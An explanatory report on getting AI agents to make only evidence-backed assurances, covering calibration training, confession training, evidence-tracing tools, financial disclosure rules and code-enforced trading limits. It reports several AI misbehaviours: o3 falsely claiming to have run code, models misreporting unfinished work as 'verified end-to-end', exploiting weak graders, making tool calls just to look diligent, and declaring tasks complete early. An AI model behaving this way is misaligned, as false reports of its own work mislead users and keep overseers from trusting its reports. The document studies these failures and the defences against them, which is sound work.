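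The training also made the model sound more certain when it was right. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December, claimed 100% confidence and added "Duh." The confidence was justified, but the same authoritative tone would make a mistake more convincing if the model misjudged what it knew.

Longer texts contain many claims, and a single confidence figure can't cover them all. Band, Li and colleagues therefore score a paragraph by what a reader can predict from it (*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, 2024). They first had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on the same subject. Another model summarized these, stating its confidence in each claim based on how often the claim appeared. They then trained Llama to write such summaries directly.

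In the second stage, a simulated reader used each new paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer, so it was −0.51 if the reader gave that answer 60% and −4.61 if a confident error left it with 1%. This penalizes false certainty much more harshly than the Brier score does. The model can't escape the penalty by deliberately answering wrong, as it could in the earlier example, because the reward depends on the right answer to a fixed question.

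Readers of the resulting paragraphs made better-calibrated predictions than readers of paragraphs from a version of the model trained only for factual accuracy, and they were right at least as often. This held for human readers, whom the researchers told to ignore what they already knew. It also held for simulated readers on science questions that the model had not trained on.

The training also carried over to short biographies, but one of them shows a limit. In a biography of the Formula 1 designer Rory Byrne, the model gave 50% and 75% confidence for specific teams he might have worked with. It used "certain" only for the claim that he had a profound impact on the sport's cars. An agent could likewise attach an assurance to a claim too vague to be wrong. Band and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy gain on biographies to less precise claims. They also note that many of the model's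 confidence statements are percentages, which are less ambiguous than ordinary phrases.

### Rewarding admissions of failure

An agent's report also covers its own actions, where there is less reason for uncertainty. OpenAI's o3 became known for making false claims about what it had done. Tests found 71 instances in which o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside the conversation, according to a summary on SegmentFault, a site for programmers.

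OpenAI blamed its graders for o3's false claims. The summary gives another possible cause, that o3 could no longer access its earlier reasoning later in the conversation. If asked how it got a result, the model would then have to reconstruct the method, and might describe what a person would have done. On factual questions, OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims than its predecessor o1, and so made more right ones and more wrong ones. In a test of facts about people, o3's accuracy was 59% compared with 47% for o1, but its hallucination rate was 33% compared with 16%. OpenAI said the cause needed more research.

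For later models, OpenAI added training tasks that were impossible to complete and rewarded the models for admitting failure. A grader ordinarily has to inspect the work to know whether a claim of success is true, but if the developer has disabled a tool that the task requires, the grader already knows that any claim to have used it successfully is false.

The method covers only the kinds of failure that the developer thinks to create. In the tests on long reviews, GPT-5.6 models still usually misled the user when they left a feasible task unfinished. Progress between models has also been uneven. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs, and in 21% when its instructions emphasized a goal more strongly. The figures for o3 were 0% and 1%, although o3 was more deceptive on average across Apollo's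 other tests.

### Confessions in a separate report

An agent that admits a fault in its main report may lose points for the fault. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that cost. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the user, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way.
2. A further instruction asks for a "confession". The model lists everything the answer was supposed to satisfy, assesses with evidence whether it did, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.
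3. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty and completeness alone.
4. That score affects only how the model learns to confess. It neither raises nor lowers the reward for the answer.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained from the misbehavior.

One of OpenAI's examples contains a small overclaim. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an 11-word opening sentence, so the sentence appeared to be the required length. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

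OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model had a 4.4% probability of breaking its instructions and then failing to confess. If this is a share of all runs, the model failed to confess in a higher share of the runs where it broke its instructions. That share would be 8.8% if it broke them in half of all runs.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which scored better while their true quality fell. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a coherent story that satisfies a grader. This explanation is less convincing for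 a claim such as "I ran the tests and they passed", which takes no more effort to write when it is false. To check such a claim, a grader would need to see the tool calls.

OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it. The user would still have received the false "verified end-to-end" claim, and would have seen the confession only if the developer showed it to them. According to OpenAI, most failures to confess occurred when instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. The prediction-market agent's oversight would fall into that group.

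### Being right as often as stated, and having checked

Confession training rewards an accurate account of what the model did, while a calibration reward depends only on how often its statements turn out to be true. A reward for grounding would depend on whether the agent had checked what it claimed. An agent can do well on calibration and badly on grounding, or the reverse.

Suppose two agents consider the same 100 prediction-market trades. As before, each trade costs $0.97 and should pay $1, but four will pay nothing. One agent never reads the rules, but it has learned that such trades pay off 96% of the time. It says "96% likely" every time and is perfectly calibrated. The trades break even at 97%, so its user should decline them all and will make no money.

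The other agent reads both sets of rules for every trade and rejects three of the four bad ones. It calls the remaining 97 "guaranteed", and one fails because a venue used its discretion in a way that was not apparent from the rules. The agent did the available checks but is overconfident, because only 99% of its guarantees held. Its user makes 96 × $0.03 − $0.97 = $1.91. A reward based only on whether the agent had read the rules would give it full marks, even for the guarantee that failed.

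A calibration reward gives agents some reason to check. An agent that honestly states its probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average without checking. If a check shows for certain whether its answer is right, it can state 100% or 0% and earn *p* on average, or more if it can also fix a wrong answer. Checking therefore adds at least *p* − *p*² to the average reward, which is 0.21 points at *p* = 0.7 but only 0.04 at *p* = 0.96. If reading the rules reduced the reward by more than that, for example through a penalty for long runs, training would teach the agent to skip them and say "96%".

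A grounding reward can make the check matter whatever the probability. Take the earlier example of a grader who gives 10 points for tested work, 6 for work that the agent admits is untested, and 0 for a false claim of testing. Suppose that this grader now sees the transcript as well as the report. For the revenue workflow, the grader would:

1. pick out the claim "verified end-to-end";
2. find the checks behind it, which covered the workflow's structure, permissions and data types;
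3. ask whether any of those results would have been different if the workflow failed when it ran;
4. give the claim 0 points because none of them would.

The agent would have earned 6 points by writing that it had checked the structure but not run the workflow. If the grader catches a share *d* of false claims and gives the rest the full 10 points, a false claim earns 10(1 − *d*) points on average. Admitting that the workflow hadn't been run therefore earns more points once the grader catches over 40% of false claims.

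The third step is the hardest to automate. The agent that monitored a release did search the logs, so a grader that checked only for a search would have accepted its claim of "No error movement at all". To reject the claim, the grader would have to detect that the search covered only one error name.

### Hedging everything and gaming the grader

Under the Brier-based reward, a model that hedges every answer to avoid the penalty for false certainty scores worse than one that gives its honest confidence. If its answers are 70% likely to be right, always giving 50% scores an average of 0.04 points per answer lower than giving 70%. Always giving its average accuracy loses fewer points, but still scores worse than separating stronger answers from weaker ones, as agents B and C in the first section illustrated. Wang and colleagues' results show that it is difficult to get a model to learn the better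 strategy through training.

The objection is stronger for methods that score words. On a test of common misconceptions, the model trained by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues raised its truthfulness score from 0.27 to 0.55, but its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. The researchers deliberately ranked accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one, and they note that this won't suit every use.

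Rewarding a model for evidence can also lead it to produce something that only looks like evidence. In its safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI lists two deceptive behaviors it had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" and "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations". Judging by the names, a model can call a tool or ask a question without needing the result. A grader that gave credit for each tool call or request for confirmation would encourage both behaviors.

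Models can also reason about the grader. In a test involving a falsified survey, OpenAI found a model reasoning that it should choose "whichever orientation will produce 'CORRECT'". A model that reasons this way may describe its evidence honestly only when it expects someone to check.

The experiment with a weak grader is the best available reply, since the model's confessions became more honest even though it was exploiting the same grader elsewhere. But the model had nothing to gain from hiding a fault in a confession. In an ordinary report, claiming to have tested something is rewarded more than admitting that it wasn't tested, so the model still has an incentive to fake evidence.

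### From quizzes to long tasks

Calibration gains shrink when questions differ from those used in training. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the model's calibration error was 0.03 on the kind of question it had trained on and 0.21 on other kinds, which was still less than half the error of the model trained only for correctness. But on unfamiliar questions, the calibration-trained model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

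None of the papers presenting these calibration and wording methods tested them on agents that use tools over many steps. Training directly on such tasks would require labels showing how each one turned out, and labels are already a significant cost for quiz questions. To reduce that cost, Ni, Bi and colleagues, in *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*, first teach a model to state how far its own repeated answers agree, which needs no answer key, and then correct it with labeled examples. Automatic tests can label a software repair within minutes, but a trade that settles in six months can't be labeled until it does.

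Training an agent to match its confidence to the evidence is harder when failures are rare. A batch of completed trades may contain no failures, and training on it would reward the agent for saying "guaranteed".

A single confidence figure for a whole plan would also not show the user which assumption to check, but it could still be a useful warning. A model trained on enough completed plans might learn that plans like this one fail more often than they seem likely to, even if it could not identify why.

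## Rules and checks that allow an assurance only with recorded evidence

Training can make unwarranted assurances less common, but developers can also try to stop them from reaching the user. To do this, developers need a rule about what evidence a strong claim requires and a way to check that the evidence exists. Regulators and auditors have long applied such rules to people. Software that applies them is newer, and its tests measure unsupported answers and missing safeguards, not how often agents write "guaranteed".

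### Rules for brokers and auditors

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Its rule on what firms may tell customers, *2210. Communications with the Public*, forbids any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading statement or claim". With a few exceptions, firms also may not predict an investment's performance. They may not leave out a material qualification if the omission would mislead. The prediction-market agent's message would probably break this rule if a firm sent it to a customer, even with "risk-free" deleted, because "you will make $0.03" is still a forecast.

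One exception resembles the rule an agent would need. A research report may give a target price for a stock if the target has a reasonable basis and the report discloses both the valuation method and the risks that could keep the price from reaching it. The rules also don't ban the word "guaranteed" outright. A firm that illustrates the benefits of deferring tax must state that the assumed return is not guaranteed and disclose the illustration's assumptions.

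The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has similar rules for investment funds. Under Rule 156, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 230.156*, sales literature can mislead by making an untrue statement or omitting a material fact. Another SEC rule, reproduced by FindLaw, treats a fund's name as deceptive if it combines "guaranteed" or "insured" with "United States", since this suggests the government backs the fund.

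FINRA has told firms that these duties extend to AI. Its guidance, *Communications with the Public*, lists as good practice ensuring that AI-generated messages to customers comply with its rules, and supervising and keeping chatbot conversations with investors. This is advice about existing rules, not a penalty for an AI-generated assurance. The same guidance describes firms whose mobile apps sent customers promissory claims, but does not attribute those claims to AI. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) states that FINRA's report for 2027 covers both AI agents and event contracts, the type of contract in the market example. Rule 2210 binds brokerage firms, so it wouldn't cover someone who runs an agent on their own account.

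Auditors deal with the same problem by limiting what they promise. Under the international auditing standard ISA 200, an auditor offers "reasonable assurance" that accounts are free of material misstatement. This assurance is high but not absolute, even when the audit is done properly, because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Accounts contain estimates, managers may withhold documents, and an audit has to finish in a reasonable time at a reasonable cost.

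*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) adapts this method to statements about agents. No one can check such a claim until it specifies the policy it refers to, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes those records, and "verified end-to-end" specifies none of these.

### What developers ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, and to be honest about what it did and didn't do. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec includes a rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence the user's behavior. By that standard, the prediction-market agent should have mentioned the rules it had not compared, since they could change the user's decision to buy.

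These documents describe how a model should behave, but they don't block a report that falls short. Anthropic had already published its constitution when it found the "verified end-to-end" claim in its review of Mythos 5. The constitution's standard for confidence also depends on what the model believes, so an agent that sincerely but wrongly thinks it has covered everything meets the standard by conveying the confidence it has. A rule that requires recorded evidence would still catch the unsupported claim.

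### Tracing a claim back to its evidence

Transcripts usually contain the evidence for a claim, but a reviewer may have to search hundreds of entries to find it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present a system that organizes the transcript around the agent's claims. It works in four steps:

1. A program copies the session's transcript unchanged and indexes every message, tool call and result. It also marks entries that are missing or that it doesn't recognize.
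2. A language model groups the entries into units of work, such as a command together with its output, and lists the files, tables and plots involved.
3. The model groups these units into phases, such as inspecting, executing, validating and making a claim.
4. It adds labeled links, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

A reviewer can then start from a claim in the final report, follow its "supports" links and open the original entries.

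One of the two case studies shows why this helps. An agent running on GPT-5.5 added a function to NetworkX, a software library, and its tests passed. The agent checked how similar functions handle missing data only after that, then corrected its own function and ran another test. The final report mentioned one passing run. The trace showed which test covered which behavior, so a reviewer could see how much the evidence for "it works" covered.

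Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers catch more false claims with LEDGER or how often its links are correct. They warn that the model's groupings and links can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", and recommend LEDGER as an aid to review, not a source of truth. In the revenue workflow, a model could easily have drawn a "supports" link from the offline checks to "verified end-to-end". To notice that the linked entries recorded no run of the workflow, a reviewer would have had to open them and know what to look for.

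Letting a model judge the links between claims and evidence would introduce many errors. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) tested an automated checker on 2,335 claims from fact-checking collections. The checker identified 428 of the 621 claims that lacked evidence (69%), but only 53% of the claims it labeled as lacking evidence actually did. These claims were not from agents' reports, but the result adds to the evidence that model judges are weak at this kind of task.

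### Searches that stop too early

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, tracked the evidence for each condition an answer had to meet. They selected 215 questions with at least three independent conditions each and gave them to agents that search the web. After each step, another model, gpt-oss-120b, recorded whether the search results supported each condition and whether the agent believed it was met. An answer counted as "underverified" if the results contradicted at least one condition or left it unsupported. Human reviewers judged this labeling to be 93% accurate.

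The records showed four patterns. Three appear in an example with four conditions, in which an agent settles on the singer Drake. The agent has evidence that he meets one condition, but it asserts that he meets another without evidence ("bare assertion"), ignores a search result that contradicts a third ("overlooked refutation") and never considers the last ("premature exit"). In the fourth pattern, "stagnation", an agent repeats searches that turn up nothing new and then answers anyway.

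Agents gave underverified answers to between 52% and 95% of the questions, though some of these answers were right. The agents used publicly available models that are well behind today's best.

Ko and colleagues then showed the agent an updated list of supported and unsupported conditions after every step, a method they call LiveLedger.

| Agent | Accuracy | Underverified answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 76.3% |
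| gpt-oss-120b, made to search longer | 41.3% | 52.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b with LiveLedger | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% | 62.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b with LiveLedger | 41.4% | 57.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch with LiveLedger | 58.9% | 51.4% |

LiveLedger reduced underverified answers by 26.5 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but making the same agent search longer reduced them by 23.4 points. LiveLedger's clearer advantages are higher accuracy and fewer turns, since the longer searches took about 27 extra. The strongest agent hardly benefited. With gpt-oss-120b, the same model also kept the agent's list and later scored the answers, so the list may have partly steered the agent toward answers that model would accept. A different model judged accuracy, so this overlap can't explain the accuracy gain.

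Newer agents also stop early without disclosing it. In *MExAS* (2026), agents searched large collections for every matching record. In just 16 of 200 runs with GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the final message acknowledged that the search might be incomplete, compared with 72 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 5.5. One of the better reports stated that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed", which shows the reader how limited the evidence is.

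Another approach is to inspect the work before accepting an agent's claim that it is done. In an example from *StructAgent* (2026), an agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences and declared the task complete after eight. A separate checking step inspected the spreadsheet, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 cells had a city. This kind of check suits tasks where a program can count the finished items. It would not reveal whether the cities were correct unless it also looked them up.

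### Checks in ordinary code

A model that checks another model can make the same mistakes. Ordinary code can apply a fixed rule every time, and an agent's arguments can't change the result. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined how much developers use such code in 26 systems that let language models trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price. They counted a safeguard as fully enforced only if it operated outside the model, so an instruction in the prompt did not qualify.

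In one example, an agent sells one option and buys another as protection. The pair can lose at most $400, while the possible loss without the protective option is $9,900. A program can calculate both figures exactly from the order, so code could verify the assurance "You can't lose more than $400" before the trade, though the assurance depends on both halves of the order going through.

Few systems make that calculation. Of the 22 that could place orders, 10 enforced some limit outside the model and only 4 enforced a maximum loss. Seventeen could trade without mandatory human approval. None of the 26 systems compared its market data with an independent source.

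A check also has to be outside the agent's control. The broker tastytrade requires a trial run before each order and issues a token as proof. But the same agent requests the token and then uses it, so the step confirms only that its two requests match. In the small project alpaca-options-agent, by contrast, code evaluates every trade first, and the model can only veto trades the code has approved.

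Wang and Saxena scored published designs, so a safeguard that a company uses but doesn't document counted as missing. The safeguards also apply only to orders, not to what the agent tells the user, so an agent limited to a $400 loss could still call the trade risk-free.

*Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) describes software that stores the results of financial calculations together with the run that produced them. Before releasing an answer, the software checks each number the agent reports against the run the agent cites. Files the agent wrote don't count as evidence, so the agent can't support an invented figure by citing its own file.

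In a test of 24 claims, the software accepted all 8 valid ones and rejected the other 16, which were 8 invented figures and 8 real figures from a different run. A simpler version, which checked only whether the number appeared anywhere in the records, accepted all 8 figures from the different run.

Results were more mixed in trials with a real model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed four small tasks and saved the correct results every time, but both of its reports on option prices described a daily rate as an annual one. The software missed this error because the number was right. In one trial, it also stopped the agent from confirming correct results. Each task took 35 to 57 seconds, although the calculations and files were finished within 21, so checking and revising took much of the time.

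### The market trade, claim by claim

The prediction-market agent can use the same approach to make its report defensible. It lists what has to be true for the $0.03 profit, then checks its transcript for evidence that it verified each item.

| Assumption | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders went through, for $0.97 in total | Checked | Order confirmations from both markets |
| Both sets of rules use the same data source, deadline and exceptions | Not checked | The agent compared only the titles |
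| Fees come to less than three cents | Not checked | None |
| Both markets will decide an unclear case the same way | Cannot be checked in advance | The rules leave such cases to the market's discretion |
| Both markets will pay what they owe | Cannot be checked in advance | Past payments are relevant but don't settle it |

The agent may state the checked item as a fact. Everything else has to remain in the sentence as a condition, and the user should know which conditions someone could still check. The strongest report it can write at this point is:

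"You own both contracts, which together cost $0.97. You will make $0.03 before fees if both markets settle the event the same way and pay in full. I have not compared their rules or looked up the fees."

Suppose the agent then reads both sets of rules, finds that they match, and learns that fees come to one cent. It can now write:

"The two markets use the same data source, deadline and exceptions. After fees, you will make $0.02 unless they decide an unclear case differently or one of them fails to pay."

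This report is much stronger, but the agent still can't say "risk-free" because two conditions remain unresolved. If it had instead found two different weather stations, as in the New York temperature contracts, it would have to withdraw the claim and warn the user.

None of these versions gives a probability, because the agent has no data to estimate one. But if the markets' terms confirm that a buyer never owes more than the purchase price, the agent can make one firm promise, that the user can lose at most $0.97 plus fees. This limit may be more useful than "risk-free" to someone deciding how many contracts to buy.

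*PRIME* (2026) formalizes this idea. It ranks conclusions by strength and looks for the strongest one that the recorded evidence permits. The ranking starts from a finished list, but in the market example, writing that list is most of the work.

### Where the rule can fail

Checking a list of assumptions won't reveal one that is missing from it. The table for the market trade, for example, omits Gebele and Matthes's assumptions that the trader may legally hold both positions and will keep them until the markets settle. A user who has to sell early could lose money even if every assumption in the table holds. Ko and colleagues had an easier problem because their questions stated the conditions.

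For common types of task, experts can write the list in advance. FINRA does this for illustrations of tax deferral, where firms must address withdrawals, penalties, investment losses and several other points. An agent could start from a similar list for trades between markets and add anything unusual about the case. For unfamiliar tasks, it can at least state what its evidence doesn't cover. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) requires every claim to include such a statement, along with its assumptions.

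The evidence may also be wrong or incomplete. A search tool that returns only the first match produces a genuine record that proves very little. Digital signatures can show that nobody altered a log, but not that the log is complete. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a proof that a record written only by the party under audit can't establish that nothing is missing. The software around an agent should therefore write the log. In *Assay* (2026), a tool for checking AI-written code, the program that carries out the agent's commands can sign the record with a key the agent never sees. Assay also treats a check as out of date once the relevant code changes. A market agent's checks would need to expire much sooner, since a quoted price may last only seconds.

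Even a complete transcript can lack the information needed to check a claim. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) examined 12 claims about the results of an agent evaluation and found that transcripts alone were not enough to settle any of them, because they omitted some of the inputs or rules behind the results. A record designed around the claims was enough to settle all 12.

Checking sometimes costs more than it's worth. Suppose that reading both rulebooks costs $0.52, the price of a bug hunt in the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues. That is more than 17 times the profit on one pair of contracts, but it is trivial for 1,000 pairs, with $30 to gain and $970 to lose. The rule doesn't require an agent to check everything, so the agent can skip the rulebooks for a single pair as long as it discloses that it did.

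Long disclosures create their own problems. A construction plan might depend on 200 assumptions, and few users would read them all. Longer explanations can also make readers more confident without improving their judgment, as Steyvers and colleagues found. One solution is to put the conditions that could change the user's decision next to the conclusion and keep the rest in a linked record. Someone still has to choose those conditions, and an agent trying to get its plan approved may choose badly. FINRA's rule for brokers sets a sensible minimum by allowing information in a footnote only if this would not hinder the investor's understanding. In the market trade, the agent should mention the unread rulebooks in the same sentence as the profit.
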